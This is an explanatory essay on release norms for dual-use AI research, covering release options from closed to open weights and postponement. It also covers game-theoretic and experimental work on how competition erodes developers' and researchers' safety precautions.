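# Release norms for dual-use AI research and competitive pressure on safety precautions

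## What does it mean to release or postpone dual-use AI research?

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for benefit or for serious harm. In computer security, a program that searches software for flaws helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An intruder could have used the same list to look for ways in. In biology, some laboratories print DNA to order. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that this DNA serves beneficial research but could in theory be used in a biological weapon, so the laboratories have to screen their orders.

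Shevlane adds that AI is dual use on two levels. People can use an existing model for good or bad purposes, and they can also modify a model that its developers designed only for good ones. A developer therefore has to consider both what the model does and how others could change it.

Releasing research means making a paper, code, a model or access to a running model available outside the group that made it. Developers can release these separately, limit who receives them, and choose when to release them. Most of the argument about dual-use AI concerns these choices.

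### What a developer can release

An AI project produces several separable things: the idea, the paper that explains it, the code, the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and the running model. Outsiders can reach the running model through a website or an API (a channel that lets their own software send it requests). The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, advises researchers to consider each part separately and to vary the amount of detail. Code that trains a model on a single processor, for instance, carries much less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

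Who gains the ability to do harm depends partly on which part of the research is released. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone examined this for voice cloning and similar techniques in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). They wrote that a finished program that anyone can run helps people with hardly any technical skill. Code, data and trained models help people who have some skill but no research team. The idea of using a cloned voice for fraud can alone help criminals who had not thought of it, so even a press interview can add to the risk.

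Withholding one part of the research rarely blocks the harmful uses while allowing the beneficial ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Shevlane argues that no amount of shared practical know-how permits only the beneficial uses.

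### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of release options, placing publicly known systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels. The table below adds a last column showing whether a developer can reverse each choice.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing is out |
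| Gradual or staged | Smaller or more limited versions first | GPT-2 | Later stages can wait; earlier ones depend on their form |
| Hosted | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes limited adaptation | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Every part, including data and code | BLOOM | No |

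Staged release means starting with smaller versions or smaller groups of users and expanding the release over time. It fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe a degree of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, started as a staged release and would count as downloadable today.

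Hosted and API access are well suited to what Shevlane calls structured access, which lets chosen users work with a model under conditions, without giving them its weights. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. An early example was OpenAI's approval of applications built on GPT-3. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

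Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, change and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes them from "open source", which traditionally includes the code, data and methods as well. Many releases that companies advertise as open leave those out. The weights matter most for misuse because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the weights.

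The line between reversible and irreversible steps thus falls between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can close an account, limit the number of requests or remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody can recall released weights, a published paper or an idea, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet. Even hosted access is not fully reversible, because weights can leak and closing an account doesn't undo what its owner has already done with the model. Stability AI, which makes image generators, first offered its Stable Diffusion model only on a hosted basis, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later.

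This asymmetry is a good reason to begin near the closed end, since a developer can open a system later but cannot easily close it again. It does not determine how long the system should stay closed. Closed systems prevent outside researchers from checking a developer's claims and concentrate power in the few companies rich enough to build them. Solaiman treats both as serious drawbacks.

Release also differs from practical access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, so few people could run the model even though anyone could download it. A closed model with a simple chat window can reach far more people, including malicious ones with little technical skill. The comparison dates from early 2025, and cost is a weak barrier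 over time. The same paper mentions small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, that run on a personal computer.

### Postponing, restricting, cancelling and pausing

A developer that postpones a release still intends to make it later. A developer that restricts a release goes ahead now, but for fewer people or in a more limited form. Leading companies were increasingly doing this with their most capable models by April 2026, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). A developer that cancels a release gives it up for good. Pausing training comes earlier than any of these, before there is a finished model to release.

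News reports often don't distinguish between these measures, and companies combine them. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed initial training of its next model from November to January, and announced a 14-day wait before newly trained models could help research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. From outside, it can be hard to tell a postponement from a cancellation. OpenAI's halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, could turn out to be either.

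The measures address different dangers. When a developer postpones a model's release, thieves can still try to steal its weights, and the developer can still use it internally, perhaps to build a stronger one. A pause in training also holds back those risks while it lasts.

Postponements also differ in how they end. According to the Partnership on AI, a developer can wait until it is satisfied with the safeguards, announce a fixed release date so that others have time to prepare, wait for an event such as news that another group is about to publish similar work, or set dates for reconsidering the question. All of these have weaknesses. A fixed date may arrive before the defences are ready. An open-ended wait may never end, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from ordinary commercial secrecy. A developer that waits for a rival to act in effect lets the least cautious group choose the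 date.

Postponing a release gives the developer and outside experts time to test for capabilities and misuses that nobody has noticed yet. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks or months and sometimes years. The developer can also use the time to build safeguards, such as filters, monitoring for suspicious activity and better protection of the weights. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic's reason for postponing some launches was weak safeguards against misuse.

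The remaining uses depend on people outside the company. Software makers can patch the flaws that a new model would expose, and governments that hear of a capability early can test it themselves and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Finding the right people to notify is harder in AI than in ordinary computer security, where a bug usually has an owner who can fix it. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so it is unclear whom a researcher should notify. It also acknowledges that in many cases such strategies will not prevent harmful use permanently, but will make it less convenient and allow time to prepare.

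### Norms, policies and laws

A release norm is a shared expectation about when and how to release research. Reputation and custom uphold it, whether or not a law backs it. In computer security, for example, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker before telling the public, and one who doesn't risks the disapproval of colleagues.

A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Google, for example, said in 2019 that it generally seeks to share its research but first reviews the potential for abuse. But Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release with open weights. Laws apply to every developer under a government's jurisdiction, and a regulator or court can enforce them. The European Union's AI Act is one such law, though the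 code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it is voluntary.

The same measure can be a company policy, a law or a norm. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a company policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes such voluntary steps from the legislation it proposes. That legislation would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If other developers came to expect such a wait of one another, it would be a norm even without the legislation.

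AI research already has a strong norm in favour of openness. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite researchers' backlash against a new journal that charged for access and the growing number of conferences that require code and data. They also note that the 2018 Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research to stay open to all but also for restricting its dissemination where misuse would endanger public health or safety. Openness lets others check results and spreads the benefits. The Partnership on AI thinks that publishing as openly as possible is probably right in most cases, so a norm of postponement would have to identify the exceptions.

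Whittlestone and Ovadya set out five questions that the field has to answer if it wants such a norm:

1. What options are there for releasing research? This covers what comes out, when, and to whom.
2. Under what circumstances should a developer use each option?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all of this, and pay for it?

Biology and computer security already have answers to several of these questions. Specialist bodies sort microorganisms by risk, and each level has its own precautions. The lowest level allows work on an open bench, while the highest requires airlocks. Response teams coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that having a procedure does not prove that people follow it or that it does more good than harm.

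For AI, Solaiman's gradient and the different forms of delay answer the first question, which has the fullest answer of the five. The second remained open in 2025, when Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model with open weights. The developer mostly decides the third and fourth alone. It knows the system best, but Solaiman argues that a single organisation rarely has the expertise to foresee the consequences. One remedy is pre-publication review, in which someone other than the authors assesses possible harm before a result appears. The Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, whom any researcher could consult. That would need a budget, which raises the fifth question, and a small laboratory is less able to pay for it than a large company.

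Even good answers to all five questions would leave the central problem, which is that the developer who waits bears the losses while much of the benefit goes to others. People whose software is patched in time and governments that get an early warning lose nothing by the delay, while the developer gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A researcher who waits may lose the credit for a discovery. The delay can also fail to protect the public. The Partnership on AI describes a company that holds its system back to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to use the gap to launch a similar system before any safeguards exist.

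## Why does competition push careful developers to release early?

A developer that wants to complete its safety precautions (testing, safeguards, security and review before release) may still release early, because the value of waiting depends on what its rivals do. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

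### A game with two developers

In this invented example, two companies have each built a model that needs three more months of testing. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to finish the tests or release at once. The numbers stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and any harm it would regret.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
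| **Company is careful** | 6 (rival gets 6) | 2 (rival gets 8) |
| **Company hurries** | 8 (rival gets 2) | 3 (rival gets 3) |

If the rival waits, the company gets 8 by hurrying and 6 by waiting. If the rival hurries, the company gets 3 by hurrying and 2 by waiting. Hurrying is therefore better for the company whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both hurry and get 3 each, although both would have had 6 if they had waited. Neither company has to be reckless for this to happen. Promises don't solve the problem, since a company that believed its rival's promise to wait would gain 2 by breaking its own.

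Now suppose that a company that hurries loses 3, perhaps through a fine, damages or lost customers. If its rival waits, a company now gets 5 by hurrying and still gets 6 by waiting. If its rival hurries, it gets 0 by hurrying and still gets 2 by waiting. Waiting is better in either case, so both companies wait and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 2 would be enough, because without it a company gains at most 2 by hurrying.

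When developers can choose among many levels of precaution, the same incentive can produce a race to the bottom. Each developer lowers its precautions because its rivals have done so or might, and all of them end up less safe than if they had decided together.

### How much safety would racing teams give up?

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

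The winner's safety level, *s*, then determines the risk to everyone. The project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

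Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Imagine that a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams that is one case in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

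*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If *µ*/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*). More enmity (*e*) raises this chance because losing is then worse for each team. More teams (*n*) also raise it, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its victory dangerous. A larger *µ* lowers it, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

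Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
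| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, including those where it would win comfortably, so caution is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it limits its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

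Both results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *µ* are low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

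### Five conditions that favour cooperation

The equilibrium describes what happens when each team takes its rivals' choices as given. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make it rational for companies to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. They name five conditions, which correspond to parts of the two-company game:

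1. **High trust.** Each company thinks it likely that the other will be careful.
2. **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if both are careful (the 6 in the game).
3. **Low exposure.** A careful company loses little if its rival hurries (the 2).
4. **Low advantage.** A company gains little by hurrying past a careful rival (the 8).
5. **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both hurry (the 3).

Trust alone isn't enough to make a company wait. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, waiting is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and hurrying is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Hurrying is worth more for every value of *p*, so even a company that fully trusted its rival would hurry. But if customers punish a company that hurries past a careful rival, and the 8 falls to 5, waiting is better whenever *p* is above one half. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which both companies wait and one in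 which both hurry, and which one occurs depends on how much they trust each other. Being open about their plans helps in this case. Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because a company that sees its rival losing trust has reason to trust the rival less.

Repeated interaction also helps companies stay careful. Askell and colleagues point out that a real race takes place over many interactions, so companies can reward or punish each other's earlier behaviour. In the original game, suppose that each company waits as long as the other does, but hurries in every later round if the other hurries once. A company that hurries first gets 8 in that round and 3 in every later one, instead of 6 each time. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 40%. But if a single release could settle the contest permanently, there would be no later round in which to retaliate, and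 the companies would be back in the one-off game. Askell and colleagues make the same point about very rapid progress in AI.

### Does a shared danger restrain the racers?

Recent models disagree about whether rivals will slow down if a disaster would ruin them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision, because every player bears it whoever moves first. That leaves only the fear of being second, which drives everyone to hurry. This reasoning is much weaker if a player can make the catastrophe less likely by holding back.

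*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms with no finish line. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between a complete pause and full pace, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. In between, either pattern is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and greater concern for future profits both favour restraint.

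Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's progress stays secret until it deploys a system, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge adds to the danger, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use knowledge only to decide how much to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously and can react when they see a rival speed up. This looks closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models several times a year. It also suggests a drawback of postponing a release in silence, since rivals who cannot see what a developer has built may assume it is far ahead.

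In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of AI companies' hurry comes from the contest to arrive first. In Gan's scenario, three companies move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk. The gap arises because each company wants the commercial prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing these forces. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

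The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. He also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't measure how strongly real companies respond to rivals. It is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the level of risk. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6% if they keep racing. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

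In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, as he notes, and it also reaches foreign rivals. The catastrophe he models is a failure or loss of control of the AI, and the model leaves out the harm that outsiders could do with the published findings. For dual-use research, the openness that removes the reason to race could also give more people access to dangerous methods.

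### Laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) complicates this result. It models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. At each step, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy what it has. A more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause the disaster.

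If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it takes the risk of cutting corners to gain an advantage. In that case, catching up lowers the danger, because the former laggard can compete without taking such risks. How worrying a rival is therefore depends on how much it minds losing and whether a gamble could succeed.

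Stafford and colleagues also find that when a technology becomes somewhat safer, competitors who had avoided its riskiest version may decide to use it, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This offsets some of the safety gain and can even raise the total risk. Their model concerns states seeking a strategic advantage, and a company that comes second may have less reason to gamble than a state that fears for its security. But the finding about safety readily applies to releases, since a developer with a new safeguard may release a model it would otherwise have kept back.

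*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the comparison with the two-company game for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities). It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, which means the 8 in the game is too high. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company that hurries can't assume its rival will stay careful. If that is right, some of the pressure comes from overestimating the rewards, and better information could reduce it without a fine or treaty.

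### People playing the race

Few experiments have yet tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 units, which tied players shared. A winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

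The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 90%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, based on their published coefficient.

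The claim in the paper's title rests on weaker evidence. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move, and then only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The researchers warn against treating the associations as causal. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. And an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, while an unsafe AI release may harm many other people. At most, the experiment suggests that people tend to match a rival's haste, which fits the importance that Askell and colleagues give to trust.

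Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game with two to five players. The effect of adding players depended on which model was playing, and models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. These results are weak evidence of what a company's directors would do, so Armstrong and colleagues' prediction about the number of teams still lacks a good experimental test.

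### What the models leave out

Arriving first is not always best, although many of the models have only one winner. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that comes later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow. Some of the research they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of the first mover. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Without one, companies still have reason to hurry, especially when they are close together, but a company that loses a few weeks can hope to recover them.

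The models also tend to assume that precautions set a team back at a fixed rate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. But some safety work helps the product, since tests that find a fault before release can prevent an expensive repair later. Askell and colleagues don't rely on such a strict trade-off. In their account, competition puts pressure on safety as long as safety work adds less to a company's speed than other uses of the same money.

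Most of the models treat building a system and releasing it as one step, a limitation that matters more for release norms. A developer can keep using a system internally while postponing its release, so models of a race to build may exaggerate how much the developer loses by waiting. They may also understate the temptation to release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hits every team, including the winner, which gives the winner a reason to be careful. But if criminals use a released system for fraud, most of the victims are neither its developers nor their customers, so the developer may lose very little.

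### When customers, courts and regulators reward care

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and customers make these companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. In the two-company game, customers who will pay more for a safe product raise the rewards for waiting, and those who avoid an unsafe one lower the rewards for hurrying. Damages and fines have the same effect as the charge of 3. A regulator can also remove the choice to hurry by forbidding companies to sell an untested product. A company that causes harm also damages its reputation, which makes it harder to win customers and partners later.

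Askell and colleagues expected these incentives to be weaker for AI than for older industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. If customers can't tell that a product is safer, a careful company can't charge more for it. Harm to people other than the customer is a further problem. In their example, a company that builds safeguards against abusive uses of facial recognition may never recover the cost if its rivals face no penalty for leaving them out. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology in 2018 for this reason. National rules can have limited effect, though, because AI companies can relocate fairly easily.

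Liability also deters companies only to the extent that they expect to pay. In the invented game, any charge above 2 makes both companies wait if they are certain to pay it. If a company thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that a court will hold it responsible, the damages have to exceed 8, which is more than the company could get by hurrying. For a catastrophe, the damages might have to exceed everything the company owns, which is more than any court could collect.

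## Why do researchers hurry to publish?

Academic researchers compete for credit. Universities and funders consider publications and citations (references to a paper in later papers) when deciding whom to hire, promote and support. Much of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever has priority, meaning whoever publishes it first. A researcher who delays a paper to investigate possible misuse may lose priority to someone who doesn't. Customers, fines and lawsuits can restrain a company, but they have little effect on academic researchers, who seldom have a product to sell.

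Machine learning adds pressures of its own. Its most prestigious outlets are annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a group that misses a deadline may wait months for the next suitable one. Researchers also post preprints, which are papers put online before other experts have reviewed them. A dated preprint establishes priority at once, so a group that fears a rival can publish on the day it finishes writing. A paper may therefore be public before a conference considers whether it is dangerous.

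Many readers also expect code, and sometimes weights, to accompany a paper, and there are good scientific reasons for this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty of reproducing results to missing code and data. Fuller release also brings citations, because other groups can more easily build on a model they can download, and they cite it when they do. A group that withholds its weights may lose some of those citations and face doubts about whether its results are real.

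### The cost of coming second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what researchers lose when a rival publishes first. They studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper appears. If two teams upload the same structure while both versions are still hidden, they have raced without seeing each other's results, and the team whose structure becomes public first wins.

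Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, though they still got 44% of the two papers' combined total. The losers' later work also received 20% fewer citations than the winners' later work, and the gap was 34% for novices. Hill and Stein found that the teams' experience and reputation did little to predict who would win, which makes it less likely that the winners were simply better scientists.

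Reputation did affect how much credit the winner received. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A well-known laboratory can therefore wait more easily than an obscure one.

Scientists also overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper, then compared their answers with the archive's records.

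| | Scientists' estimate | Archive's records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

If AI researchers exaggerate to the same degree, some of their hurry comes from mistaken fears, and publishing figures like these might reduce it. Nobody appears to have made the same measurements in machine learning.

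### Less time for the most important projects

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition makes the science worse. Their model resembles the races between companies. A scientist who works longer on a project produces a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

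To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts available to researchers at the start. The archive also records how precisely each structure fits the experimental data, which gives an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 60% more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a substantial difference.

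The result hardly changed when Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of the proteins, which might make important ones harder to solve. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups also did worse on promising proteins, but the drop was much smaller than for other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate shortens work on promising projects by more than four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

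Although they cared less about priority, the structural-genomics groups also released their structures over a year sooner on average, largely because they rarely waited to write a paper. They spent somewhat longer on promising proteins than on others, while their competitors spent less time on the promising ones.

An experiment supports the claim that competition causes the hurry. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was probably working on it too and others that this was unlikely. The 309 who replied planned to spend 11 months on the project if they expected a rival and 17 months if they didn't. Those who expected a rival also scored 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks, with a drop of 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. The project was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers who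 feel rushed shorten their projects far more than they reduce their planned checks.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they generally had to start again with new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive was founded in 1971. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

### From proteins to AI

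Hill and Stein would expect the same pattern elsewhere if three conditions hold: researchers agree on which projects are promising, coming second carries a real penalty, and quality depends more on steady work than on lucky breakthroughs. Much of machine learning seems to meet the first condition, because researchers can see from shared benchmarks which problems remain open. The third fits safety precautions fairly well, since a team that spends another month testing a model for misuse will usually learn more about it.

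The second condition is less certain. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little, while two groups can solve the same machine-learning problem by different methods and both receive credit. AI researchers also routinely circulate preprints, whereas 80% of structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never did. Preprints give AI researchers earlier warning of a rival's work, but also a faster way to publish first. When Hill and Stein extended their experiment to nine other fields, none of them computer science, researchers in all nine said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks.

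The larger gap is in the meaning of "quality", which for a protein structure is accuracy. Another team can replace an inaccurate structure, but a dual-use model can be excellent science and still be dangerous, and a later version may not undo its release. The protein studies support the claim that competition for credit leaves less time for checking. They do not measure whether researchers skip assessing misuse, which many would not have done anyway.

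Structural biology once had a norm against racing. In the field's early days, when a team had grown crystals of a protein, it announced this, and other scientists usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein report that the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. AI is already a large field, so a similar custom would probably be hard to enforce there too. There are other ways to protect the credit of researchers who take their time. Some journals, for example, have promised not to penalise a paper when a rival has just published the same result.

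### How machine learning researchers view openness

Researchers are less opposed to caution than these incentives might suggest. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The survey ran in September and October 2019, before ChatGPT and the commercial boom that followed.

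Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, including 20% who strongly agreed. The question described this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. Respondents were not asked whether a reviewer should be able to stop a paper, which is the harder question for a norm of postponing publication. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

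Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, showing each respondent three of them. Eighty-four percent said that researchers must always share a general description of the methods. Support was also high for sharing the results and a detailed account of the methods. On average, respondents thought that the field should encourage but not require researchers to share code, training data and the trained model. Only 22% said that researchers must always share the trained model. Answers from academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

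Few researchers in 2019 would therefore have objected on principle to a norm of withholding dangerous weights. A norm of withholding methods would have met much more resistance, although a description of a method can sometimes be the dangerous part. Respondents were more often academics and had somewhat weaker citation records than non-respondents, so the survey's results may apply less to the leading company laboratories.

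*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a newer survey, covers how much of the reviewing process conferences should make public, so it does not update these figures. About 70% of its respondents thought that publishing rejected manuscripts with their authors' names could deter people from submitting poor AI-generated papers. Researchers evidently expect reputation to affect what their colleagues submit, but the question concerned the quality of papers rather than their potential for harm.

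### What conferences have tried

Conferences can change these incentives because they award much of the credit. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a group of ethics advisers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.

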